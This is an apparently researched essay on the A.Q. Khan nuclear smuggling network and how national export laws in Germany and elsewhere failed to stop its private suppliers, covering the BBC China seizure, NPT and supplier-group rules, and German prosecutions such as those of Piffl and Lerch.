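# The A.Q. Khan network and the national laws that failed to stop its private suppliers

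## How the Khan network worked and what the treaty asked of its members

Abdul Qadeer Khan was a Pakistani metallurgist who built up the uranium-enrichment programme behind his country's nuclear weapons. From the 1970s he bought the equipment for it abroad, much of it from engineers and firms in Europe. Later he and several of his suppliers sold enrichment equipment and designs to Iran, North Korea and Libya. This loose group of engineers, brokers and firms is usually called the Khan network. It fell apart in late 2003 and early 2004, after American, British, German and Italian authorities seized centrifuge parts from a ship bound for Libya. MacCalman (2016), in *A.Q. Khan Nuclear Smuggling Network*, links middlemen and businesses in more than 20 countries to the network and finds that very few of its members have been successfully prosecuted.

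Much of the legal aftermath took place in Germany, Switzerland, South Africa and Malaysia. All four were parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, under which most states renounce nuclear weapons and accept inspection. The treaty's rule on nuclear exports binds governments, but many of the people who sold to Khan were private suppliers, meaning persons or firms that sell controlled goods or knowledge for gain, without acting for their own government. Only national law applied to them. The history of the network therefore includes how governments turned, or failed to turn, their treaty commitments into laws that customs officers and prosecutors could use.

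### Buying a centrifuge plant in pieces

A gas centrifuge is a fast-spinning machine that enriches uranium, raising the share of the one isotope able to sustain a chain reaction. The same type of machine can produce slightly enriched uranium for power reactors and highly enriched uranium for weapons. A single centrifuge enriches very little, so a plant needs thousands of them working together, along with uranium in gas form, equipment to feed the gas in and draw it off, electrical drives, and staff who can keep it all running. In *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (2006), Albright and Hinderstein of the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, count roughly 100 different components in the more advanced of the two centrifuge models that the network sold.

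Pakistan's industry in the 1970s was too weak to develop centrifuges without extensive foreign help. Khan had taken centrifuge designs out of the Netherlands, but he relied on foreign businessmen and experts for the goods he needed to use them. He could hardly order a finished plant, since the established nuclear suppliers have exported no complete enrichment plant since that decade, as Blackford (2005) notes in *Multilateral Nuclear Export Controls After the A.Q. Khan Network*, a paper from the same institute. But much of what goes into a plant, or into the workshops that make its parts, consists of dual-use items, meaning goods, programs or technologies with both civilian and weapons uses. Machine tools and high-strength metals are examples, and an order for either can pass for ordinary trade. Albright and Hinderstein write that Pakistan's weapons programme still needed foreign spare parts,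 special materials and instruments in 2006, which gave Khan a continuing reason to keep up his contacts.

### From buying to selling

In January 1984, long before he had finished his own buying, Khan met Libyan officials and offered to sell them centrifuge technology, according to *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), the last full report on Libya's programme by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The Libyans thought the project was beyond their country's means and did not pursue the offer. Safeguards are the inspections and accounting the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

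Iran became the first major customer. It received designs and sample centrifuges in 1987, and in the mid-1990s two containers of an older centrifuge model that Pakistan was replacing. By Iran's account, its officials met with the network 13 times between 1994 and 1999. Other approaches failed. In October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, an intermediary using Khan's name offered Iraqi intelligence a weapon design and help with enrichment. Iraq's nuclear officials suspected a sting operation and asked for a sample, which they later said they never received. Egypt and Syria reportedly turned down offers.

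Much less is known about the network's deliveries to North Korea. *AQ Khan Redux*, Daniel Salisbury's 2023 commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, puts the delivery at around two dozen centrifuges and some measuring equipment, in about 2000.

Libya's eventual order was far larger than any of these. Libya first bought technical information around 1990, but its officials felt they had overpaid, and it did not renew contact until 1995. It received 20 assembled centrifuges of the older model in 1997, with parts for 200 more, and two of the newer model in September 2000. It then ordered 5,000 of the newer machines and later raised the figure to 10,000, which with all the supporting equipment came to about a million components. Albright and Hinderstein estimate that the finished plant could have made enough highly enriched uranium for more than ten weapons a year. In late 2001 or early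 2002, the network also gave Libya documents on how to design and build a nuclear weapon.

Surplus Pakistani stock could not fill an order of that size, so the network had to organise manufacture. *Remarks at the National Defense University* (Bush, 2004) gave the official American account of the roles. Khan was the director, leading scientist and main salesman. B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, managed the money and shipping, using a computer company as cover. Procurement agents in Europe, the Middle East and Africa bought what the network did not make and set up front companies to deceive legitimate sellers.

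Workshops did the manufacturing, and roughly half a dozen of them were important, Albright and Hinderstein report in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*. They included a factory in Malaysia, an engineering firm in South Africa and several shops in Turkey. A workshop would import metals and equipment, make its part, and send it to Dubai under a false end-user certificate, the document in which a buyer states who will use the goods. Workers there repackaged the part for Libya. Sending goods through a third country in this way is called transshipment, and it can hide their destination. In Blackford's reading, the United Arab Emirates, which includes Dubai, had little clear obligation at the time to scrutinise such traffic.

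The division of labour made the trade hard to see from any single country. The IAEA concluded that the centrifuge know-how came from one source, while intermediaries subcontracted the manufacturing. It names 13 countries from which equipment or components came. An official in one of them would typically have seen a shipment of machined parts bound for a trading company in Dubai. According to Albright and Hinderstein, some of the manufacturers knew no more than that official, and a prosecutor who must prove knowledge has no case against a firm that was deceived.

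Analysts disagree about how much the customers gained. Albright and Hinderstein think it unlikely that Iran could have developed centrifuge enrichment without the network. Salisbury, in a commentary for RUSI, is more sceptical. Some of the merchandise was so poor that Khan had to send replacements, much of Libya's equipment barely left its packing crates, and other research suggests that a determined state might manage without such a supplier. The two views are closer than they look, because drawings and samples save years for a country with engineers able to use them, as Iran had, but do little for a country without such engineers. Libya never got the rotating parts of the newer centrifuge, so nobody can say how it would have fared with a complete delivery.

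### The seizure of the BBC China

Western intelligence agencies had watched Khan since the late 1970s. They suspected his dealings with Iran by the early 1990s, and by 2000 American intelligence had at least partly penetrated the network. But whenever the United States confronted Pakistan, Pakistani officials denied the accusations, and Washington was unwilling or unable to produce enough evidence to change their position. Washington also did not want to disrupt its other dealings with Pakistan.

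In 2003 the American and British governments decided to act. On 4 October the BBC China, a German-owned ship carrying goods from Dubai to Tripoli, made an unscheduled stop at the Italian port of Taranto. The United States had reportedly asked the shipping company to divert it. According to one account that RUSI relays, American and Italian officials gave the captain the numbers of the containers they wanted, and US military trucks drove them to a guarded warehouse. The ship's manifest listed the contents of the five containers as used machine parts, but the containers held thousands of centrifuge components from the Malaysian factory, which had already sent three shipments.

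Both governments kept the seizure quiet at first. They were already talking with Libya about ending its weapons programmes, and the cargo let them show how much they knew without exposing their sources. On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it was giving up its nuclear weapons programme. It then opened its sites and purchasing records to the IAEA, and much of what outsiders know about the network comes from that disclosure.

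American officials credited the seizure to the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI), an informal arrangement for stopping shipments related to weapons of mass destruction, which President George W. Bush had announced on 31 May 2003. But Boese (2005), in *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented*, quotes John Wolf, then assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, who called the operation "separate" from PSI and traced it to earlier efforts against Khan. A foreign official familiar with the operation agreed. Condoleezza Rice credited PSI with the seizure in 2004 and again on 27 May 2005, but four days later she said only that the initiative had provided the "framework for action". Stephen Rademaker, another senior State Department official, said that when several PSI members take part in an interdiction, nobody can really say whether it counts as a PSI operation.

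The Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2018) presents both positions without choosing between them. Wolf's version fits the dates better, since the intelligence work had begun years earlier and the initiative had existed for four months. PSI also gave its members no new legal powers. In either version, intelligence services were responsible for the success, after the export controls of the countries along the route had let the goods through.

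### Khan's confession and pardon

Pakistan's president, General Pervez Musharraf, was reluctant to arrest Khan, whom most Pakistanis regarded as a national hero. Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, later recalled phoning Musharraf in early 2004 to warn that the United States would go public within weeks. The authorities arrested Khan on 31 January. On 4 February he admitted on television that he had secretly supplied North Korea, Libya and Iran, and Musharraf pardoned him shortly afterwards, according to the Arms Control Association's *Father of Pakistani Bomb Sold Nuclear Secrets*.

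Khan received the pardon in return for helping to uncover the network, but he was still under house arrest in 2006. He died in 2021. He maintained that he had acted without the knowledge of any Pakistani government, which many experts doubt. Pakistan let the IAEA submit written questions to him but allowed no foreign investigator to question him in person. Albright and Hinderstein found that by 2006 Pakistan had detained many other people and prosecuted none of them.

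Between 1998 and 2000, Pakistan issued orders that banned the export of fissile material and required a certificate from the country's Atomic Energy Commission for other nuclear goods. The orders exempted agencies under the Ministry of Defence and let a trade official waive the regulations for any enterprise. Lin, in *The AQ Khan Revelations and Subsequent Changes to Pakistani Export Controls*, finds no sign that Khan used these loopholes. Khan had little or no supervision, so he didn't need them. In September 2004 parliament passed an act with prison terms of up to 14 years, but the foreign minister said it would not apply to past conduct.

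The NPT also did not require Pakistan to stop Khan, because Pakistan had never joined it. Any treaty duty to stop the trade fell on the countries where his suppliers lived and worked.

### What Article III.2 covers

The NPT's export rule is the second paragraph of Article III. Each party undertakes not to provide nuclear material, such as uranium or plutonium, to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless the nuclear material involved is under safeguards. A non-nuclear-weapon state is any state other than the five that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers. The same rule covers equipment or material "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing what the treaty calls special fissionable material, which is essentially plutonium and enriched uranium.

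This sets a condition on exports but is far from a ban. Blackford points out that it leaves inspectors to prevent proliferation. Iran and Libya were both parties to the treaty, with safeguards agreements that covered all their nuclear material, and both hid the relevant work from the IAEA. A government that looked only at Libya's legal status could have concluded that the condition was met.

The phrase "especially designed or prepared" was a separate problem, because the treaty neither defines it nor lists any equipment. Specialists can easily apply it to a part that fits only a centrifuge, but it is little help to a customs officer with a crate of machined aluminium, and a court that may send someone to prison needs a more precise definition. The lack of a list also gave governments an excuse. In 2004 the Malaysian police argued that the NPT did not control centrifuge components because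 it did not list them. Blackford considers this a plausible legal position for a state that had accepted no list, though he expects that most other parties to the treaty would call such exports improper.

### The lists that suppliers agreed

The exporting countries had noticed the problem almost at once. Between 1971 and 1974, a group of 15 states met in Vienna under Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor, to settle what the phrase covered and on what terms they would export. They wanted common terms partly for commercial reasons, so that no country could win orders by being laxer than its competitors. The group produced the trigger list, which names specifically nuclear items that members may export only under safeguards. The list is so named because exporting an item on it "triggers" the safeguards.

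According to the Zangger Committee's (2026) paper for that year's NPT review conference, members added a few items of enrichment equipment to the list in 1978, further detail on gas centrifuges in February 1984, and a much longer enrichment section in April 1994. So when Pakistan first sought equipment in Europe, the list contained far less on centrifuge parts than it did by the time of the Libyan order.

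The Committee agreed from the start that its decisions would not legally bind its members. Instead, the members exchanged notes in which each declared that it would implement the understandings through its own export laws.

India's nuclear test of 1974 prompted seven supplier states to form a second body, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). It too is informal, and its common rules have no legal force. Its founders included France and Japan, which had not yet joined the treaty. Because the NSG is not limited to interpreting Article III.2, it could go further than the Zangger Committee. It adopted a similar trigger list but also controlled technology, including blueprints like those Khan had brought from the Netherlands. After the Gulf War of 1991 exposed a secret Iraqi weapons programme, the NSG added a list of dual-use items, which can help make trigger-list equipment or the weapons themselves.

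Under the NSG's rules for dual-use items, a government should refuse an export if the item would be used for a nuclear explosive or in an uninspected fuel plant, or if there is an "unacceptable risk" of diversion, meaning that a lawfully sold item is moved to a forbidden user or use. The buyer has to declare what the item is for and where it will be. In 1994 the NSG also tightened its rule for trigger-list items. Even if the buyer accepts full safeguards, the supplying government must be satisfied that the export will not contribute to nuclear weapons. A government that applied this principle could refuse a customer such as Libya regardless of what agreements it had signed.

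Rules like these depend on the judgement of the officials who apply them. Governments differ in how much intelligence they have and how much weight they give to commercial or diplomatic interests. As of 2000, only the United States regularly checked what happened to licensed goods after shipment, according to a study that Blackford cites.

Even a long control list leaves out items that a determined buyer can adapt. A catch-all control covers these by requiring a licence for an unlisted item when the exporter knows, or is told, that it is meant for a weapons programme. In 2003, Germany blocked a shipment of aluminium tubing to North Korea that fell below the strength threshold of the NSG's dual-use list, because officials had concluded that the tubing would be used in centrifuges. The NSG's guidelines did not yet include a catch-all rule, so exporters were subject to one only where a government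 had written it into national law. Blackford favours such controls but warns that they require intelligence and enforcement that newer supplier states may not have.

The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA introduced in 1997, is an agreement between a state and the IAEA that legally binds the state once in force. It widens inspectors' rights of access and requires the state to report its exports of trigger-list items. The state must also declare any manufacture on its territory of certain key parts, including centrifuge rotors. However, each country chooses whether to accept a protocol, and by July 2005 only 69 had one in force. A government also cannot report the manufacture of centrifuge parts if it does not know that a workshop is making them.

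### From a treaty duty to a criminal offence

None of these arrangements made any sale a crime. A private supplier can face prison only if a legislature has passed a law that forbids exporting controlled goods without a licence and sets a penalty. A ministry then has to copy the international lists into a national control list and keep it up to date. Licensing officials have to recognise suspicious applications, customs officers have to stop goods that travel without a licence, and a prosecutor has to prove what the exporter did and, usually, what the exporter knew. If the national list omits an item and there is no catch-all control, exporting it is not an export offence, whatever the treaty requires of the state. The Malaysian police concluded that the factory that made the parts on the BBC China had committed no such offence.

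The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) considers a country's national law when deciding whether to admit it, and its *Participants* page lists a "legally-based domestic export control system" among the factors. States outside the group faced no comparable scrutiny until April 2004, when UN Security Council Resolution 1540 obliged every state to have such laws.

The table shows the status of the treaty and the additional protocols in the four countries when the BBC China docked at Taranto. The treaty dates come from the Dutch government's treaty database, under *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, and the protocol dates come from the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024).

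| Country | Joined the NPT | Zangger Committee | NSG | Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1975 | Member | Participant since 1974 | Signed 1998, not yet in force |
| Switzerland | 1977 | Member | Participant since 1978 | Signed 2000, not yet in force |
| South Africa | 1991 | Member | Participant since 1995 | In force since September 2002 |
| Malaysia | 1970 | Outside | Outside | Not signed |

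Malaysia was the first of the four to join the treaty, on the day it entered into force, but it had accepted the fewest commitments beyond it. Its government signed an Additional Protocol in November 2005 and had still not brought it into force at the end of 2024. The joining dates also matter for the earlier trade, because the NPT did not yet bind Switzerland when Khan began buying in Europe, and South Africa stayed outside it until 1991. By 2003, however, Germany, Switzerland and South Africa had all accepted the trigger list and the dual-use list. South Africa, where a workshop was making equipment for Libya, also had an Additional Protocol in force. A lack of international commitments can therefore explain the Malaysian case at most.

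## Germany, from early exports to Pakistan to the trial of Gotthard Lerch

By the end of 1975 West Germany belonged to both the NPT and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and its Foreign Trade Act made it a crime to export controlled goods without a licence. German firms still supplied Pakistan's enrichment programme for most of the next two decades. Ricke (2012), in *Der Aufstieg Pakistans zur Atommacht und der Beitrag deutscher Unternehmen*, follows six of the resulting criminal cases, mostly through the courts' judgments, and concludes that German controls were dismal before 1990 and much better afterwards. He has some stake in this conclusion. Klaus-Peter Ricke worked at the Customs Criminal Investigation Office in Cologne from 1989 to 2006, according to *Pakistan's Rise to Nuclear Power and the Contribution of German Companies*, a notice from PRIF, the Frankfurt peace research institute that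 published his study. The judgments mostly support his conclusion, although the trial of Gotthard Lerch, an engineer who helped to equip Libya, fits it less well.

### Goods that needed no licence

German firms are free to export anything the law does not restrict, and a firm that meets the conditions for a licence can sue to get one. Michael Rietz, a lawyer who defended several German exporters, mostly over deliveries to Iraq, explains this in *Germany's Export Control Law in the New Millennium* (2002). Until the early 1990s, only goods in Part I of the national export list needed a licence, so an exporter could lawfully sell Khan an unlisted item even if he knew what Khan wanted it for.

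In 1979 Team Industries, a firm near Stuttgart, sold Pakistan 31 frequency converters for an enrichment plant, at a price of about 2.2 million marks. The British manufacturer flew them straight from London to Rawalpindi. Because the goods never passed through Germany, Team's part in the sale counted as licence-free transit trade, and prosecutors had no offence to charge. Another firm, NTG, reportedly sent Khan's laboratory 130 tonnes of raw aluminium for centrifuge casings. The court that later convicted NTG's managing director, Rudolf Ortmayer, did not deal with the aluminium. Ricke thinks this was because it had not been on the list.

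For some years it was unclear whether the list was valid. Before 1987 the government amended it by circulating drafts among ministers and counting silence as consent, and administrative courts questioned whether such amendments had any force. The Hanau regional court therefore set aside 23 shipments of a zirconium alloy used in reactor fuel, totalling about 26 tonnes, when it tried Ortmayer in 1990. It sentenced him to five years for other exports. His customer was Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission, a rival of Khan's laboratory.

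The officials who applied the list had little chance of catching anyone. About 85 people in the federal licensing office handled around 100,000 applications a year, by Rietz's figures, or more than 1,100 each. Customs officers at the border usually lacked the technical knowledge to recognise nuclear equipment. Auditors could visit a company, but they had no right to search it and depended on the papers it chose to show them. They made about 450 visits in 1989, when tens of thousands of German firms traded abroad. Some officials also seem not to have cared much. When Ortmayer asked the licensing office about his alloy, an employee told him not to count on a licence, then added that nobody could tell the stuff from stainless steel by looking at it.

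Government policy encouraged this attitude. In June 1974, five weeks after India's first nuclear test, the research centre at Karlsruhe agreed to cooperate with Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission on the whole range of peaceful nuclear technology, including enrichment. The United States also tried and failed to persuade the West German government not to sell Brazil a complete set of fuel-cycle technology, as NPEC's *German Nuclear Export Policy and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* recounts.

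### Albrecht Migule's uranium-conversion plant

Albrecht Migule, a businessman in Freiburg, sold Pakistan a plant for making uranium hexafluoride, the compound fed into centrifuges as a gas. Ricke considers this the most important unlicensed German export to Pakistan. Migule's firm, CES Kalthof, signed three contracts between November 1976 and March 1977, worth about 15 million marks in total. It shipped the plant in 62 consignments between May 1977 and April 1980, declared as equipment for a chemical factory. Customs officers did not recognise what the equipment was and cleared every consignment. The customs administration also provided Migule with a warehouse.

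Migule knew that the plant needed a licence and never applied for one, so gaps in the export list do not explain this case.

The German government had also been warned. In the spring of 1979 the CIA found employees of two German firms working near a uranium mine in Pakistan. Washington told the German government at once but did not name the firms until June 1980, and the British government sent the same information in July. The Economics Ministry saw no reason to act. One of its officials noted in September that the licensing office had never heard of CES Kalthof through licence applications or other correspondence. This was not evidence that the firm was innocent, because a firm that exports without licences has no reason to write to the licensing office.

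The ministry ordered an audit only in October, after the British had sent further details. The regional finance office had the results by February 1981 and began proceedings for an administrative fine. It informed the public prosecutor only after the press, including the magazine *Stern*, had reported on the exports that summer. On 11 March 1985, almost six years after the CIA's discovery, the Freiburg local court gave Migule a suspended sentence of eight months and ordered him to pay 30,000 marks. The prison term was less than a quarter of the statutory maximum of three years, which was itself light.

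The prosecutors did not pursue Heinz Mebus, an engineer and a friend of Khan from their student days in Berlin. Mebus had managed the project for Migule and had probably brought him the business, and Ricke finds it incomprehensible that nobody pursued him. Mebus's engineering office went on supplying Khan's laboratory and, according to a later judgment, had no other line of business. Audits and customs checks of his exports over the following decade turned up nothing that would have justified an investigation.

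### The reforms of 1990 and 1992

In 1987 nuclear companies in Hanau were suspected of mishandling radioactive waste and diverting fissile material, and in January 1988 a parliamentary committee of inquiry began work. It then emerged that a German businessman, Jürgen Hippenstiel-Imhausen, had built a poison-gas factory at Rabta in Libya. Ricke treats Rabta as the turning point. Rietz puts more weight on German deliveries to Iraq, which international inspectors uncovered after the 1991 Gulf War. Germany tightened its export rules in 1990 and again in 1992, so the inspectors' findings can explain only the second change.

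The reforms introduced a catch-all control for unlisted goods. The ordinary maximum sentence rose in several steps from three years to five, and to 15 in especially serious cases. An offender could also lose the entire proceeds of an illegal deal. The government began to require companies seeking licences for sensitive goods to name a member of top management as personally responsible for export compliance. This does little good in a small firm whose managing director is the offender, but it makes it harder for the board of a larger company to blame subordinates.

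By 2002 the licensing office also had about four times as many employees as before and a quarter as many applications. Earlier controls had depended on what exporters wrote on forms. From the spring of 1992, customs investigators could also monitor the mail and telephone calls of people they had factual grounds to suspect of planning a serious export offence, provided that three judges in Cologne agreed.

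The new rules had weaknesses that Rietz knew well because he used them to defend his clients. A catch-all control applies only if the exporter has positive knowledge of the intended use, which is often hard for a prosecutor to prove. The rules also changed so fast that they left gaps in which nobody could establish guilt. Local judges rarely knew this field of law, and Rietz admits that he took advantage of this to negotiate mild sentences.

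Investigators first used the surveillance power on Mebus, applying for it in October 1992 after another tip from abroad. Mebus died that December, but the intercepted calls and letters exposed Martin S., his son-in-law and business partner, who had sent Khan's laboratory more than 9,500 magnets for centrifuge bearings earlier that year. A court in Nuremberg gave Martin S. a two-year suspended sentence in 1997.

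### Ernst Piffl and the unfinished part

Another son-in-law of Mebus, Ernst Piffl, was also in the trade. He was the managing director of Team Industries, the firm behind the frequency converters of 1979. In 1988 the Pakistani embassy in Bonn asked him for scoops, the small tubes that draw separated gas out of a centrifuge, and within a year he had shipped about 10,000 of them. He contracted for many more in the early 1990s. In October 1993 customs officers at Stuttgart airport stopped a box of 1,000, which Piffl had declared as casings for ballpoint pens. Investigators had been listening to his calls and knew the box contained scoops.

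At his trial in Stuttgart, Piffl argued that the law did not require a licence for the tubes he had sold. The export list named finished scoops, he said, but his tubes were straight and still needed bending before they could go into a centrifuge.

The court based its answer partly on a preliminary note to the list, quoted in *Team GmbH and Ernest Piffl*, a case study from the Institute for Science and International Security on exportcontrols.info. Under the note, an unlisted component is controlled if its maker designed it specifically for a listed product and it has no other use. The court added that bending the tubes was easy and, in Rietz's account, needed no special tools. It concluded that the unbent tubes were already centrifuge parts. A different ruling would have let any supplier avoid the controls by leaving the last step to the customer.

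Other German courts closed similar loopholes. Anton Eyerle, who had sent Iraq missile fuses in pieces, was sentenced to five and a half years after the judges ruled that a weapon part still counts as one if the buyer can assemble it with a screwdriver, pliers and a soldering iron. In 1992 the Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest criminal court, heard the appeal of a physicist who had helped Ortmayer sell Pakistan tritium, a gas that increases the yield of nuclear weapons. According to the judgment on the legal website HRRS, he knew that a hydrogen bomb took about 100 grams. He reasoned that the 0.8 grams he had helped to supply were harmless. The judges held that the nature of the substance mattered, regardless of the quantity.

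Piffl also claimed that he had not known what the tubes were for. The evidence against this was strong, and nearly all of it was in Germany. Since 1973 he had been in friendly contact with officials of Pakistan's nuclear programme, including Khan. He owned classified drawings of centrifuge parts. Each tube cost about 20 marks, far more than a pen part would. According to exportcontrols.info, the court found that he should have known of a possible nuclear use. Ricke, who worked from the judgment, reports the stronger finding that Piffl knew, or at least assumed, that the tubes would go into centrifuges. Piffl acted with intent if he assumed this and shipped the tubes anyway, but was only negligent if he merely should have known.

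Piffl, who had been an informant for Germany's foreign intelligence service, eventually made a partial confession. In July 1998 the court sentenced him to three years and nine months in prison and fined him 432,000 marks. The institute's case study, which relies on press reports, gives the prison term as three and a half years.

### Gotthard Lerch's first acquittal

Gotthard Lerch worked from 1972 to 1985 for Leybold-Heraeus, a leading German maker of vacuum pumps. He was in charge of its deliveries to the Dutch enrichment plant at Almelo, and Ricke writes that Lerch met Khan through this work. Lerch later testified that Khan came to the company with a Pakistani delegation in 1976, according to the US Consulate Frankfurt cable *Defendant Testifies on Relationship with A.Q. Khan in Export Control Trial* (2008). Between 1977 and 1981, Lerch travelled to Pakistan about twice a year to give technical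 advice.

Acting for Pakistan, Lerch and his colleague Otto Heilingbrunner had a Swiss company build vessels for heating and cooling uranium hexafluoride. The vessels went to Pakistan through France. In September 1986 German ministries agreed to suggest a criminal investigation and to ask Switzerland for mutual legal assistance, the procedure by which prosecutors obtain evidence from another state. They did not order a search until April 1987. By then the journalist Egmont Koch had told customs investigators what he knew, and the ministries expected his article in *Stern* on 28 April. The search took place on 27 April. As in Migule's case, the press seems to have determined when the authorities acted.

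Switzerland refused to assist with an export charge, so the Cologne prosecutors instead used the law against unfair competition and accused the two men of taking manufacturing documents to Switzerland for their own gain. In April 1992 the local court acquitted both for lack of proof.

### Extradition and the failed trial in Mannheim

Lerch was living in Switzerland when Libya's disclosures exposed him again. German investigators accused him of helping to develop centrifuges for Libya and of taking four to five million Swiss francs for the work between 2001 and 2003. According to the Bundesgericht's *1A.108/2005* (2005), a ruling by Switzerland's highest court, a German judge issued a warrant on 11 November 2004 and the Swiss authorities arrested Lerch two days later. He fought his extradition and, according to Omnilex's *Extradition detention upheld despite challenge to necessity*, challenged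 his detention without success.

The warrant included a count of aiding attempted treason, presumably because the details of the Almelo centrifuges were state secrets under a 1970 treaty between Germany, the Netherlands and Britain. Many states do not extradite people for political offences, and treason is the standard example. Germany dropped the count to get Lerch back. The Federal Prosecutor's Office, which had wanted to bring that count, then regarded the remaining charges as a local matter, its spokeswoman said in a Reuters report carried by Oneindia (2006). State prosecutors in Mannheim took over the case.

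Lerch's trial opened on 17 March 2006, with charges under the Foreign Trade Act and the War Weapons Control Act. According to Phalnikar's *German Trial Could Shed Light on Global Nuclear Nexus* (2006), prosecutors alleged that Lerch had received 55 million marks, about 28 million euros, for supplying Libya with centrifuges, manuals and control systems. In July the court suspended the proceedings and released him on bail. It later let him return to Switzerland.

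Accounts differ on why the trial collapsed. DW's *German on Trial for Role in Global Nuclear Mafia* (2008) attributes the collapse to a finding that the government had withheld documents. DW's *Nuclear Advice* (2008) blames the Swiss authorities for shredding bomb plans that the defence regarded as evidence. The shredding cannot have been the cause, because the Swiss government did not order it until late 2007, after the collapse. US Embassy Berlin's *German Court to Resume Trial Against A.Q. Khan-Linked Defendant Gotthard Lerch* (2007) cites a dispute over jurisdiction and unanswered requests for evidence from Switzerland, Liechtenstein, Malaysia and South Africa. The embassy's explanation is compatible with the finding about withheld documents, and later events support it.

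The jurisdiction problem arose because Germany had changed its procedural rules during the investigation, assigning serious export cases to federal prosecutors and the higher regional courts. The Federal Prosecutor's Office, which had lost responsibility for the case when the treason charge was dropped, got it back, and the Stuttgart court began a new trial in June 2008.

### What the prosecutors could not prove

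In July 2008 Lerch unexpectedly took the stand. He said it had never occurred to him that Pakistan wanted anything other than nuclear energy, and that the sales department had handled the contracts. The American diplomats who followed the trial remarked that he did not explain how he could advise on equipment without knowing what the deals were about. His denial about sales in the 1970s, though implausible, was not evidence of what he had known about Libya 25 years later.

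The choice of statute depended on what Lerch knew. In Arms Control Today's *Germany Convicts Khan Associate*, a German diplomat said that with treason excluded, prosecutors could use the Foreign Trade Act or the more severe War Weapons Control Act. The latter carries up to 15 years for serious violations, such as exporting materials for nuclear weapons as part of a group committed to that end. Piffl's tubes fitted only a centrifuge, which went a long way towards proving what he knew. Lerch's contribution was vacuum piping, which has many civilian uses, so prosecutors needed witnesses who had discussed the customer with him to prove his knowledge.

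Tahir, the network's manager, was in Malaysia and unavailable as a witness at Lerch's trial. Gerhard Wisser, a German engineer in South Africa who had worked on the Libyan plant, had named Lerch as a partner in a statement supporting his plea there, according to an American cable on the website Scoop. Germany sent South Africa ten requests for assistance between 2005 and the end of 2007. South Africa did not reply to eight of them. Its officials answered the other two informally, saying they would have to finish their own investigation first, which the Germans thought might take three or four more years. The South Africans showed no interest in letting Wisser testify by video link. A German court could probably not have admitted material passed on informally.

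The prosecutors also got little help from other governments. Sigrid Hegmann, one of the prosecutors, told American diplomats that only Switzerland, Liechtenstein and Malaysia had fully answered Germany's 15 requests for help, according to US Consulate Frankfurt's *A.Q. Khan Associate Lerch Avoids Jail Time in Deal* (2008). The governments that answered partly or not at all included the United States and Britain, whose intelligence services had uncovered the Libyan order. Hegmann said the prosecutors settled because of this lack of help.

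Under a deal that capped his sentence at six years, Lerch confessed to helping design and produce the pipe systems made in South Africa for a centrifuge plant in Libya. The prosecutors dropped the allegation that he had built and supplied the centrifuge system itself. On 16 October 2008 the court sentenced him to five and a half years for export violations. Ricke gives five years, but the consulate and Arms Control Today both give five and a half. Lerch also had to pay 3.5 million euros, which was the court's estimate of his earnings and an eighth of the sum alleged in Mannheim. He had already spent 22 months in custody according to the consulate, or 21 according to DW. The judge took off another year because the case had lasted almost four years, and Lerch could expect to spend the rest of his sentence on probation.

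### Later prosecutions

Three years earlier, in November 2005, a Munich court had applied the reformed law to a trader, whom Ricke calls V., and sentenced him to seven years and three months for 23 export violations. Some of the goods went to Khan's laboratory. Ricke calls this the longest sentence that a German court had ever passed for a proliferation offence, though he considers V.'s conduct far less grave than Migule's. Customs investigators had found V. without a foreign tip, while looking into the aluminium tubing that Germany stopped on its way to North Korea. In his case, all the kinds of evidence that the Lerch prosecutors had to request from abroad were available in Germany. Investigators had his order book and his telephone calls. They could also show that, after a German supplier warned him that a batch of carbon fibre needed a licence, he declared it as glass fibre.

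Cases involving Iran followed. In December 2006, a Düsseldorf court convicted two defendants of illegally exporting sensitive technology to the country (US Consulate Düsseldorf, *German Court Convicts Two in Illegal Exports Case to Iran*, 2006). Mohsen Vanaki, who had brokered high-speed cameras and radiation detectors for an Iranian weapons programme, received only a 22-month suspended sentence. The prosecutor appealed, seeking three years and four months in prison, according to Albright and Walrond in *Decision Reached on Vanaki Case*.

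In 2013 investigators examined a planned delivery of special valves, worth many millions of euros, through companies in Turkey and Azerbaijan. The valves also had ordinary industrial uses, but the investigators proved that the buyers wanted them for a heavy-water reactor in Iran, which could have produced plutonium for weapons. Four defendants received long prison sentences, according to *Violations of the Foreign Trade and Military Weapons Control Act*, an account by Germany's federal prosecutor (the Generalbundesanwalt). Prosecutors thus won convictions even though the deal involved dual-use goods and intermediaries in third countries, but the prosecutor's office still describes such cases as particularly demanding.

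They also take many people to investigate. When Lerch's first trial opened, the journalist Mark Hibbs told Phalnikar that Germany's export laws were no longer the problem and that the authorities lacked the money and staff to detect smuggling. Ricke made a similar complaint in 2012. Company audits had risen to at most 1,500 a year during the 1990s and had since fallen back to about 1,000.

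## Switzerland, the Tinner family and the destroyed evidence

German prosecutors in the Gotthard Lerch case did not have enough evidence because other governments did not send it. Swiss investigators had seized a huge store of files from three other members of the Khan network: Friedrich Tinner, an engineer from eastern Switzerland, and his sons Marco and Urs. In 2007 the Swiss government ordered the police to destroy the files. By the time the family worked on the Libyan order, Swiss law made such work a serious crime. But the CIA had paid the Tinners for their help, and their papers included designs for nuclear weapons, so the government had its own interest in how the case ended.

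### What Swiss law covered

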